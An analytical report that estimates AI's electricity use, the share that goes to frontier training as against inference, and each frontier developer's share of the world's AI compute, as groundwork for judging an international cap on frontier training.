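# How much of AI's electricity demand comes from frontier training, and what a cap on it would change

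## What is being measured: training, inference and the power they use

Artificial intelligence runs in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that need electricity both to compute and to stay cool. AI companies use these chips to develop new models and to run finished ones for their users. A cap on frontier training would affect development by setting an international limit on the compute used to train the most capable models. "Compute" means the computing work done on AI chips, or the chip capacity available to do it. Versions of the cap differ in exactly what they limit.

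Energy interests, meaning utilities, power producers, suppliers of equipment and fuel, and the regions that host data centres, gain from AI's demand for electricity. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) calculate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centres could account for a third of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. According to S&P Global (2026), the largest cloud companies have contracted 135 gigawatts of clean energy capacity, 70% of it in the past two years. Anyone selling into that growth has an obvious reason to oppose limits on AI.

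A cap on frontier training can remove only the electricity demand that comes from frontier training. If that is a small part of AI's electricity use, energy interests have less to lose than their opposition might suggest. They would lose even less if companies reallocated the freed chips to other work, because the chips would go on using electricity. Published estimates of training's share differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

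### How companies make and use a model

AI development starts well before the training run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe companies running experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing which ideas work, and training models they never release.

Next, in pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to reduce its errors. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then refines the model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts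 at a task and the developer's software adjusts the model according to how those attempts score.

The final training run is the run or runs, including post-training, that produce a released model. Development compute is all the compute a company uses to make models, which covers final training runs, experiments, data generation and unreleased models. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's analysis, calls this R&D compute. Denain and Wu object to the common division into "two big buckets", training and inference, because it hides the difference between a final run and development as a whole. Counting only the final run as training gives a much smaller number than counting all development compute.

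Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a trip itinerary that someone requests from a chatbot. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute for each request. Companies also run inference for themselves, for instance when a model generates its attempts in reinforcement learning, so serving users, which means running inference for customers, is only part of all inference.

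Few companies do all this at the largest scale. The frontier developers, those that train the most capable models, are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured here in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Energy is the total electricity used over a period, measured here in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1 GW load that runs all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

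The electricity a training run uses depends on how long it lasts as well as how much power it draws. A run that draws 200 MW for 90 days uses 0.43 TWh, as much as a 49 MW load running all year. Comparing the run's 200 MW with the average power of all AI would therefore overstate its share of the year's electricity by a factor of about four.

Gigawatt figures in company announcements often describe something other than electricity in use, such as contracted capacity, which is power a company has arranged to receive, sometimes at unbuilt sites. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other companies, had about 3.7 GW under contract in mid-2026 but only 1.5 GW active, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (2026). The rest may arrive late. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints Towards 40GW* describes utilities that promise to supply,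 for example, 500 MW in 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers are not available sooner. Forecasters need to know how far along each project is. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from a research institute for the electricity industry, draws on state data for operational capacity, construction in progress and announced plans.

Installed capacity is the most power that equipment already in place can draw. The figure depends on what is counted. The H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a reference, is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allots it about 1,450 watts to include the rest of the server and other computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses add to that. Facility overhead, known in the industry as PUE, is the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment.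 Companies do not always make clear what their power figures include. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's published gigawatts most likely refer to computing equipment, but allows a one-in-ten chance that they cover whole facilities, in which case the figure for equipment would fall by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

Actual power draw is lower still. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, measured servers with four H100s each, then simulated a year at two data centres filled with them. A 10 MW site running training and fine-tuning jobs peaked at about 73% of its rated power, even with every server busy. A 1 MW site serving users peaked at 80%. When an average of 80% of the servers had work, mean draw was 59% of rated power at the training site and 66% at the site serving users. These figures exclude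 cooling. The training jobs ran on at most 16 servers, so they are weak evidence about a frontier run, which might well keep its chips closer to their power limit.

In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, O'Brien (2026) expects real sites to use between 50% and 80% of their power capacity, depending on the facility overhead, how much of the floor holds working equipment and how heavily that equipment is used. The giant data centres that O'Brien counts would use about 530 TWh a year at 50% and almost 850 TWh at 80%.

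### One company, many training shares

An invented company, Halden, shows how the answer depends on what is counted. Halden is the only frontier developer in its world and keeps its million H100s switched on all year. Final training runs take up 5% of the chips' time, experiments and other development 45%, and serving users 50%.

Training takes 5% of Halden's compute if "training" means only final training runs, and 50% if it means all development compute. Final training runs are therefore 10% of development compute, which is the kind of ratio that Denain and Wu estimate for real companies.

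These are all shares of chip time. Converting them to shares of electricity requires knowing how much power a chip draws during each kind of work. In their main case for 2030, Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers run at 80% utilisation in training and 20% in inference, and that an idle server draws 20% of its rated power. They use "utilisation" to mean the fraction of a server's maximum computing output in use. Other authors use it to mean the fraction of maximum power, and Vercellino and colleagues use it to mean the fraction of servers with a job to do, so the term needs to be defined each time. If power rises linearly from idle to full load, a training server draws 84% of its rated power on average and an inference server draws 36%.

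Applied to Halden, with a facility overhead of 1.15, this gives about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip in development and about 0.6 for each chip serving users. Development draws 0.7 GW and serving users draws 0.3 GW, for a total of 1 GW, or 8.76 TWh over the year. Development therefore takes up 50% of the chip time but uses 70% of the electricity, and final training runs take up 5% of the chip time but use 7% of the electricity.

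Development's share is different when measured by spending. Suppose Halden pays $3 an hour for each chip in its development cluster and $2 for each chip that serves users, which it rents on longer contracts. Development then accounts for 60% of the spending.

Counting operations, the individual calculations that chips perform, gives yet another figure. Denain and Wu point out that final runs keep chips busy more consistently than experiments, which involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If Halden's chips achieve 40% of their peak computing speed in final runs, 20% in other development and 18% when serving users, final runs account for 10% of all operations, twice their share of chip time.

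| Unit | Final training runs | All development compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 5% | 50% |
| Dollars | 6% | 60% |
| Operations | 10% | 55% |
| Kilowatt-hours | 7% | 70% |

*Training as a share of everything Halden does, by what one counts and in what unit.*

It is unsettled how far shares of electricity differ from shares of chip time. In Halden's case, the gap comes almost entirely from the assumption that chips serving users are underused much of the time. This is plausible because, as Vercellino and colleagues note, operators of inference sites are likely to keep spare servers, since training jobs can wait in a queue but users will not. When servers are busy, though, the difference shrinks or reverses. In their simulation, the inference site had the higher peak relative to its rating. But they also cite earlier measurements in cloud data centres by Patel and colleagues, in which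 training left only about 3% of headroom below the power limit and inference left about 21%. If Halden's users kept its chips as busy as its researchers do, development's share of the electricity would fall back to about half.

Power also varies within each kind of work. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of individual chips every tenth of a second across 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs of serving requests. Chips drew more power while processing a prompt than while generating the answer, and in fine-tuning their power dropped whenever the system paused to save its progress. Handling 256 requests together instead of one at a time cut the energy for each unit of output by a factor of 17 to 72. A count of chips or answers is therefore only a rough guide to electricity use unless one also knows how the company runs its chips.

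Unlike Halden, real developers use more than one type of chip. Analysts add up these mixed fleets in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak computing speed of one H100. The unit is better for comparing computing power than electricity use. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents but needs only about 1.4 times the power of an H100. If a company trained on GB200s and served users on H100s, training would make up a larger share of its total in H100-equivalents than in kilowatt-hours.

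So far the total has been Halden's own compute. Suppose that in Halden's world all AI draws 7 GW on average, all data centres draw 35 GW, and all electricity use comes to 3,500 GW. Halden's final training runs, at 0.07 GW, are then 1% of AI's electricity, 0.2% of data centres' and 0.002% of the world's. The shares for its development compute are ten times as large. The difference between one developer and all AI matters in reality too, because a lot of AI compute lies outside the top developers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* explains. Companies also use AI chips to recommend advertisements, for example.

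Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own customers, and it is debatable whether that compute should count as the developer's or the cloud company's. Epoch AI thinks this choice could shift its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10–25%. Counting that compute as the developer's makes training a smaller share of the total, even though the amount of training is the same.

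Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) concludes that inference probably dominates AI's energy demand. As support, a footnote compares the electricity used by the final training run of one model, Grok 4, with the electricity that all AI used in 2025. Inference may still dominate, but this comparison is poor evidence for it because it leaves out every other company's training runs and the experiments behind all of the runs, including Grok 4's.

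To assess a cap, it is useful to measure training in kilowatt-hours, because energy interests supply electricity, and to compare it with all the electricity AI uses. Training means only final training runs if the cap stops there, but all development compute if the cap also covers experiments. The estimate starts from AI's total electricity use and narrows to the frontier developers' share. After a check of the published percentages, it divides each developer's compute between final training runs, other development and serving users, with work that mixes training and inference assigned to one of these categories. The largest known training runs and the sites that host them then provide a separate, bottom-up check. The result is used to calculate how much demand a cap would remove and which energy interests would lose by it.

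## Estimating how much electricity AI uses in total

No meter separates the electricity AI uses from the rest of what data centres use. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, though Spencer and Singh had to infer Amazon's part from its water use. The companies do not disclose how much of that electricity went to AI.

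Adding up chatbot queries does not give the total either. Ritchie (2026), in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, supposes that people send chatbots 10 billion text queries a day and that each uses 1 watt-hour, a high figure for text. That comes to 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of what AI data centres used in 2025. The other 98% went to an unknown mix of uses, including training, video generation and AI built into search, advertising and office software. Analysts therefore estimate the total from the equipment companies buy or the data centres they build.

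### Counting equipment

Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory start from the number of servers shipped, and Spencer and Singh use the same approach for the whole world. Both teams get shipment data from market research firms, mainly IDC and Omdia. They add each year's shipments to the servers already installed and subtract those that have reached the end of their lifespan, which Smith and colleagues put at five years for servers with AI chips. They then multiply the number of servers of each type by its average power, add the power used by storage and networking equipment, and multiply the total by the facility overhead.

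Average power is the hardest part. A server's rated power is the maximum on its specification sheet, and even a busy server usually draws less. Smith and colleagues use this formula:

average power = rated power × [U × b + (1 − U) × i]

Here U is utilisation, the fraction of the server's maximum computing output used over the year, b is the fraction of rated power the server draws at full load, and i is the fraction it draws when idle.

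By this method, US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Smith and colleagues calculate growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which implies about 234 TWh and 300 TWh. Their main case for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Of the inputs they tested alone, the utilisation of inference servers affects the result most. Raising both the idle power of AI servers and the utilisation of inference servers from 20% to 30% adds 133 TWh in 2030. Cutting chip shipments by 15% removes 71 TWh, and shortening the chips' lives by a year removes 59 TWh.

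Spencer and Singh estimate that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of all electricity and 17% more than in 2024. They project 945 TWh in 2030, and 833 to 1,008 TWh in their other cases.

The shipment data are estimates, because chip makers rarely publish unit counts. Analysts usually divide revenue by an estimated average price. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia, using the company's remarks to investors to split each quarter's revenue between types of chip. Forecasts are even less reliable. Smith and colleagues compared successive releases of IDC's data and found that recent ones lowered the number of chips expected in 2030 by as much as half but raised expected revenue, because the market is moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. IDC also uses the global total of custom AI chips, such as Google's, as its figure for the United States. Smith and colleagues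 keep that assumption in their main case because they have no better figure.

The two teams nearly agree about the recent past. Spencer and Singh estimate that US data centres used 224 TWh in 2025, while Smith and colleagues' growth rate implies 234 TWh. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the teams share a method and data suppliers. Their estimates for 2030 are far apart, at 426 and 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues found a similar gap between their results and the IEA's previous report, and attributed it to how sensitive the results are to assumptions about shipments.

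### Counting projects

EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, adds up the data centres that developers are building or planning and makes assumptions about how many will open. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) sets out three scenarios for the United States in 2030. In the low scenario, most projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning are operating, and data centres use 9% of the country's electricity. The medium scenario includes everything under construction, 75% of advanced plans and 10% of early plans, which brings the share to 13%. The high scenario adds the remaining advanced plans and 30% of the early ones, which brings it to 17%. Across the scenarios, data centres use roughly 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, up from 177 to 192 TWh in 2024.

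This method shows where demand will appear, which matters to utilities and host regions, and it does not depend on guesses about chip sales. Its weakness is that developers announce far more than they build. In Texas, according to Spencer and Singh, requests to connect large loads, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton (2026) therefore treats EPRI's estimate as showing where developers want the grid to expand. EPRI also warns that new sites take years to fill up and usually peak well below their stated capacity.

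The scope differs slightly too. EPRI includes cryptocurrency mining in its capacity estimates and Smith and colleagues leave it out.

Comparisons in gigawatts need even more care because the figures can measure different things. EPRI (2026) gives its high scenario as 94 GW, close to the average power that 790 TWh a year requires. Smith and colleagues convert their smaller 649 TWh into 148 GW because they count the capacity of the grid connections that data centres would need, and assume that sites use half of that capacity on average. Their figure in gigawatts is therefore higher than EPRI's, even though they expect less demand.

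### AI's part of the total

Most data centre electricity still goes to ordinary computing, such as websites, video streaming, banking and storage. Ritchie cites an IEA figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2025, which is 32% of all data centre electricity use and about 0.5% of the world's. Spencer and Singh find that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, and they project that it will reach 465 TWh in 2030, or 49% of the data centre total.

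They define an AI-focused data centre as one with large numbers of servers that contain specialised AI chips. These sites also hold some ordinary equipment, and conventional data centres may hold some AI chips, so the electricity used by AI-focused data centres is not quite the same as the electricity used by AI.

Estimates for the United States seem to depend on whether they count AI workloads or AI-focused sites. EPRI estimates that AI workloads account for 15–25% of data centre electricity today, which is 35 to 58 TWh out of 234 TWh. Ritchie thinks AI-focused sites probably use around 2% of US electricity, or roughly 80 TWh. Neither estimate comes with enough detail to tell which is more accurate.

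Smith and colleagues count AI servers wherever they are, and expect the servers alone to use 55% of US data centre electricity in 2030, or about 357 TWh. Including overhead, which they calculate multiplies electricity use at AI facilities by 1.136, raises the total to about 405 TWh, or 62%.

| Source | Scope and year | All data centres | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and Singh | World, 2025 | 485 TWh | 155 TWh, AI-focused sites |
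| Spencer and Singh | World, 2030 | 945 TWh | 465 TWh, AI-focused sites |
| Smith and colleagues | US, 2024 | 192 TWh | no figure |
| Smith and colleagues | US, 2030 | 649 TWh | about 405 TWh, AI servers with overhead |
| EPRI | US, 2024 | 177–192 TWh | 15–25%, "currently" |
| EPRI | US, 2030 | 380–790 TWh | no figure |

*Estimates of data centre electricity use and the part that goes to AI. The 155 TWh is as Ritchie gives it.*

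### From chips to terawatt-hours

Counting AI chips provides a partly independent check on the 155 TWh figure, and a rate for converting chips to electricity use that can also be applied to a single company. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were operating.

Epoch AI estimates power demand by multiplying the rated power of every chip sold by 2.5, to allow for the rest of the server, networking, cooling and other losses. The result is about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every chip runs at full power at the same time. It works out to 1.5 kW for each of the 20 million H100-equivalents.

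The multiplier may be too high. Spencer and Singh describe a current Nvidia rack that holds 72 chips rated at 1 kW each and needs 130 kW in total, or 1.8 kW per chip. Multiplying this by 1.145, the facility overhead that Smith and colleagues calculate for AI sites in 2024, gives about 2.1 kW per chip, which suggests a multiplier of 2.1. With that multiplier, each H100-equivalent would need about 1.25 kW.

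The last step is to convert maximum power to average power. The low and high cases use 50% and 80% of capacity, the ends of O'Brien's range for real sites. The middle case uses 65%, near the top of the 59% to 66% range that Vercellino and colleagues simulated.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents running | 16 million | 16 million | 20 million |
| Maximum site power for each | 1.25 kW | 1.5 kW | 1.5 kW |
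| Maximum site power in total | 20 GW | 24 GW | 30 GW |
| Average draw as a share of maximum | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Average power | 10 GW | 15.6 GW | 24 GW |
| Electricity over a full year | 88 TWh | 137 TWh | 210 TWh |

*Electricity needed to run the world's AI chips of late 2025 for a year. The high case assumes that every chip sold is running.*

In the middle case, a million H100-equivalents draw about 1 GW on average and use 8.5 TWh a year. The low and high cases give 5.5 and 10.5 TWh. These rates are suited to the world's mix of old and new chips, but a single company's rate depends heavily on which chips it uses. Under the same 65% assumption, a fleet of only H100s would average about 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent, and a fleet of only Nvidia's newer GB200s about 0.6 kW.

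The 137 TWh is not directly comparable with the IEA's 155 TWh. It is the electricity that the chips in place in late 2025 would use in a full year, whereas the IEA's figure covers 2025, and many of those chips arrived partway through that year. Spencer and Singh put growth in AI-focused demand at 50% that year, while Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, describes data centre power requirements as roughly doubling annually. If the fleet grew steadily at a rate in that range, its average size during 2025 would have been 72% to 82% of its size at the end of the year. Scaling the middle case down accordingly gives 100 to 110 TWh for 2025, about a third less than the IEA's figure.

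Ordinary equipment at AI sites could account for part of the gap. Epoch AI's count also covers only the five largest chip manufacturers, so it leaves out the chips Meta designs for itself, which shipped in 2024 in nearly the same numbers as Google's, according to Smith and colleagues. But the most likely explanation is utilisation. Spencer and Singh take their utilisation rates from Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, which assumed that inference servers ran at 40%. Smith and colleagues have since lowered this to 20% or less after talking to people in the industry. If an idle server draws 20% of its rated power, lowering utilisation from 40% to 20% cuts an inference server's average draw from 52% of rated power to 36%. This reduction of about 30% would close most of the gap if most AI servers run inference.

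### How training and inference differ as electrical loads

The utilisation of inference servers affects both AI's total electricity use and training's share of it. That share depends on s, training's share of the chips, and r, the ratio of the average power of a chip used for training to that of a chip serving users. Training's share of the electricity is s × r ÷ (s × r + 1 − s).

Training's power demand is steady over days but not over seconds. The chips in a large training cluster all compute at once, then all pause to exchange data, so their power use rises and falls together. Spencer and Singh cite AI data centres where demand swung by tens of megawatts, about half of rated capacity, in less than a second. Because of the pauses, average demand is lower than peak demand. Operators can smooth the swings with software, but this may use extra electricity without doing any more training.

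Demand for inference depends on when people want answers, so the spare servers that operators keep for busy periods are mostly idle at other times. But the US Energy Information Administration assumes in its 2026 outlook that server demand is essentially flat through the day, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026).

For Halden, Smith and colleagues' assumptions give an average power draw of 84% of rated power in training and 36% in inference, a ratio of 2.3. These averages assume that a busy server draws its full rated power. If b is instead set to the peaks in Vercellino and colleagues' simulations, 73% for training and 80% for inference, the averages fall to 62% and 32%, and the ratio falls to just under 2.

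The ratio could fall further if idle power is higher than the 20% that Smith and colleagues use, which comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some of the experts they consulted suspected that it could reach 50% at commercial sites, where operators may keep chips in a more active state so that they respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip company supported the 20% figure but did not confirm that it holds once customers are running the equipment. At 50%, the ratio would be 1.5.

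The largest unknown is how heavily inference servers are used. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has verifiable data on this, and they take their 20% figure from their assumption about ordinary servers in corporate data centres. If training and inference servers are equally likely to have work, as in Vercellino and colleagues' simulations, the ratio falls to 0.9, meaning a chip serving users consumes slightly more electricity than one in training.

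| Assumptions | Ratio | 10% of chips | 30% of chips | 50% of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference at 20% utilisation, idle power 20% | 2.3 | 21% | 50% | 70% |
| Inference at 30% utilisation, idle power 30% | 1.7 | 16% | 42% | 63% |
| Inference at 20% utilisation, idle power 50% | 1.5 | 14% | 39% | 60% |
| Both kinds of server equally busy | 0.9 | 9% | 28% | 47% |

*Training's share of electricity when it has 10%, 30% or 50% of the chips. The top three rows put training servers at 80% utilisation and ignore the gap between full load and rated power.*

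A ratio above 2 seems unlikely for frontier developers. They are short of chips and have good reason to fill quiet hours with research or with work that customers don't need immediately. Smith and colleagues cite a news report in which Google claims "100% utilization" even for eight-year-old AI chips. Google may only mean that every chip has a job assigned to it, but even that suggests its chips are not mostly idle.

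The power peaks that Patel and colleagues measured in cloud data centres give a ratio of only 1.2, though averages could differ more. A working ratio of 1.25 is a reasonable compromise, with 0.9 and 2.3 as the limits. At 1.25, training uses 12% of the electricity if it has 10% of the chips, and 56% if it has half of them. The adjustment is modest unless inference chips are idle most of the time, in which case it could double a small training share.

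### Working totals

A sensible estimate of AI's worldwide electricity use around the end of 2025 is 155 TWh a year, an average of 18 GW. This is the IEA's figure for 2025, and it lies between the 137 TWh from the chip count and the roughly 190 TWh that the IEA's figure implies for the larger fleet in place by December. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 210 TWh. The 485 TWh estimate for all data centres is more certain, because most of it is ordinary computing, which analysts have studied for longer.

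The total for 2026 will be higher. AI would use about 230 TWh after another year of 50% growth, or 310 TWh if its use doubled. Ostrovsky's mid-2026 estimate of "tens of gigawatts" is compatible with either figure.

Estimates for 2030 differ by a factor of about two. Spencer and Singh's 465 TWh for the whole world is only slightly more than the 405 TWh that Smith and colleagues' figures imply for the United States alone. Those US figures would imply a world total of about 900 TWh if the United States used 45% of AI's electricity, the share Spencer and Singh project for data centres generally. That total is probably too high, since Smith and colleagues assign every custom AI chip to the United States. Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if present trends continue. Spencer and Singh doubt that the supply chain can keep up in the near term,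 citing analysts who think production of the specialised memory in AI chips can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027.

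## Finding the frontier developers' share of AI compute

A cap on frontier training would apply only to companies that train frontier models. It would not affect the chips Meta uses to select advertisements or those a start-up rents to generate video. An estimate of how much compute a cap could affect therefore has to multiply the frontier developers' share of all AI compute by the fraction they use for training rather than inference. If the developers had 40% of AI compute and used half of it to develop models, development would account for 20% of AI compute. Applying that half to all AI compute would give 50%, which is 2.5 times the correct figure.

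The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI. In May 2026, it argued that the five frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but called its figures for each company tentative. It published fuller estimates in September with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). "Use" here means the capacity available to a developer, including idle chips and chips owned by others. It excludes chips that a developer's parent company rents to others.

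### How Epoch AI estimates each developer's compute

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total capacity over several years. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by its chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), gives 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia chips each year in the same mix that Nvidia was selling. For example, if H100s made up 60% of a year's sales by power, Epoch AI assigns them 60 MW of every 100 MW that OpenAI added that year. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. Compute grew faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt.

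OpenAI's cloud bill provides a check on the power figure. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on rented compute in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the prices of the time. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, when the bill implies about 30% more compute than the power figure.

The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. A rival's estimate may be biased, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. About half of that power probably goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver roughly 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, against nearly 1,000 for the rest of the fleet. The resulting median estimate is 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Site data support this, since Amazon's Trainium campuses alone probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000. Cloud spending fits the estimate less well.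 Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2025, only 42% as much as OpenAI, though the memo puts its capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain some of this gap.

SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because most of it was in two data centres near Memphis whose chip counts the company has largely disclosed.

Google DeepMind's and Meta Superintelligence Labs' shares are the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI has good estimates of the chips their parent companies bought, but neither parent publishes how much its AI lab gets. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks 3.4 million of them were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which includes selling Gemini, DeepMind's main model, to companies. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's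 work uses 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall.

The evidence for those guesses is not entirely consistent. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research took about 40% of Google's capacity. With half going to the cloud business, that would leave only about 10% for advertising, search and free Gemini users. One of the figures is probably wrong, or they measure different things.

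Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running. Epoch AI assigns 52% of them to Meta's AI lab, a split it calls "vibe-sy", and adds a small amount of rented compute. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 thought that 50–60% of Meta's chips ran its recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Meta moved sharply towards frontier AI later that year.

| Developer | Median, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
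|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its published power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at the lab's part |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's part |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Chip counts at known data centres |
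| Sum of medians | 6.13 | | |

*Compute available to the five frontier developers at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's September 2026 launch post.*

Guesses about Google and Meta account for 42% of the total. The low ends of the five ranges add up to 4.3 million and the high ends to 8.8 million, but the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the total is probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million.

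### The share of the world total

The count of 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold, assumes that chips take one quarter to install. If they take two quarters, only about 12 million were running.

| World total | H100-equivalents | Five developers' share |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million | 31% |
| Chips running, one-quarter delay | 16 million | 38% |
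| Chips running, two-quarter delay | 12 million | 51% |
| The same, with Google's and Meta's fleets also reduced | 12 million | 47% |

*How the frontier developers' share depends on the delay between the sale of a chip and its use.*

The last row corrects an inconsistency by reducing the compute of Google's and Meta's labs along with the world total. A longer delay means fewer chips were running at those two companies as well as in the rest of the world. Epoch AI's range implies that, with a two-quarter delay, about 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's were running. This lowers the five developers' total to about 5.7 million.

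A delay of one quarter seems more accurate. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to put delivered hardware into use, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Some chips wait longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers them to a server assembler, well before they reach a data centre. The best single estimate of the developers' share is therefore 38%, with a range of about 33% to 47% because of uncertainty in the developers' own compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the world total, still counts retired chips, which makes the estimated share too low, but it also omits smaller manufacturers, which has the opposite effect.

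The share of electricity may be slightly lower than the share of compute. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic imply that computing equipment needs about 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the five developers' chips need 6.7 GW, or 7.7 GW after multiplying by 1.145 for facility overhead. This is 32% of the 24 GW that all running AI chips need in the middle case above, and 39% of the 20 GW in the low case. These shares of AI's 155 TWh a year amount to 50 to 60 TWh. This estimate assumes that frontier developers keep their chips as busy as everyone else does. If they keep them busier, their share of the electricity is higher.

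### What the other chips do

About 10 million H100-equivalents were running outside the five developers. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that about 0.8 million of these ran Meta's recommender systems and about 0.7 million ran Google's internal services, such as advertising, search, maps and translation, excluding what DeepMind used. Together that is a tenth of the world's AI compute. These systems pay for themselves. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spent watching Instagram videos, and its advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year.

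Nobody has a good breakdown of the remaining 8 million or so. Epoch AI lists the likely users as smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and developers of image, video, audio, biology and robotics models. Cloud companies rent chips to all of these groups. Microsoft and Amazon also develop large models, and Epoch AI knows little about how much compute they use for this. If either has a frontier-scale programme, a cap would bind more than the five companies counted here.

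The five developers' total also excludes the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, because OpenAI did not pay for it. Epoch AI does count Anthropic's similar arrangements, which Anthropic pays for. Including this Microsoft compute could raise the share from 38% to as much as 41%. Leaving it out makes sense when judging a cap, because these chips serve users and OpenAI probably cannot move them to research.

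Shares of ownership differ greatly from shares of use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google holding about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use. If a cap left these two developers with chips they did not need, the owners would still have the chips, buildings and power contracts, and would look for other customers.

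### Chinese developers

All five companies are American. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the explorer does not yet cover the leading Chinese developers, largely because Epoch AI knows the US industry better. An international cap would presumably apply to the Chinese developers too.

Estimates of Chinese compute vary with what they include. Epoch AI's count of owners gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, without smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and arrives at 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

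| Source of compute | Median, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | about 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |

*ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to China.*

Without the chips rented abroad, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records, similarly finds that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. The chips inside the country are therefore reasonably well counted. The number rented abroad is less certain. ChinaTalk's 90% range is 600,000 to 1.8 million, and the big American cloud companies would not tell it how much of their compute serves Chinese firms.

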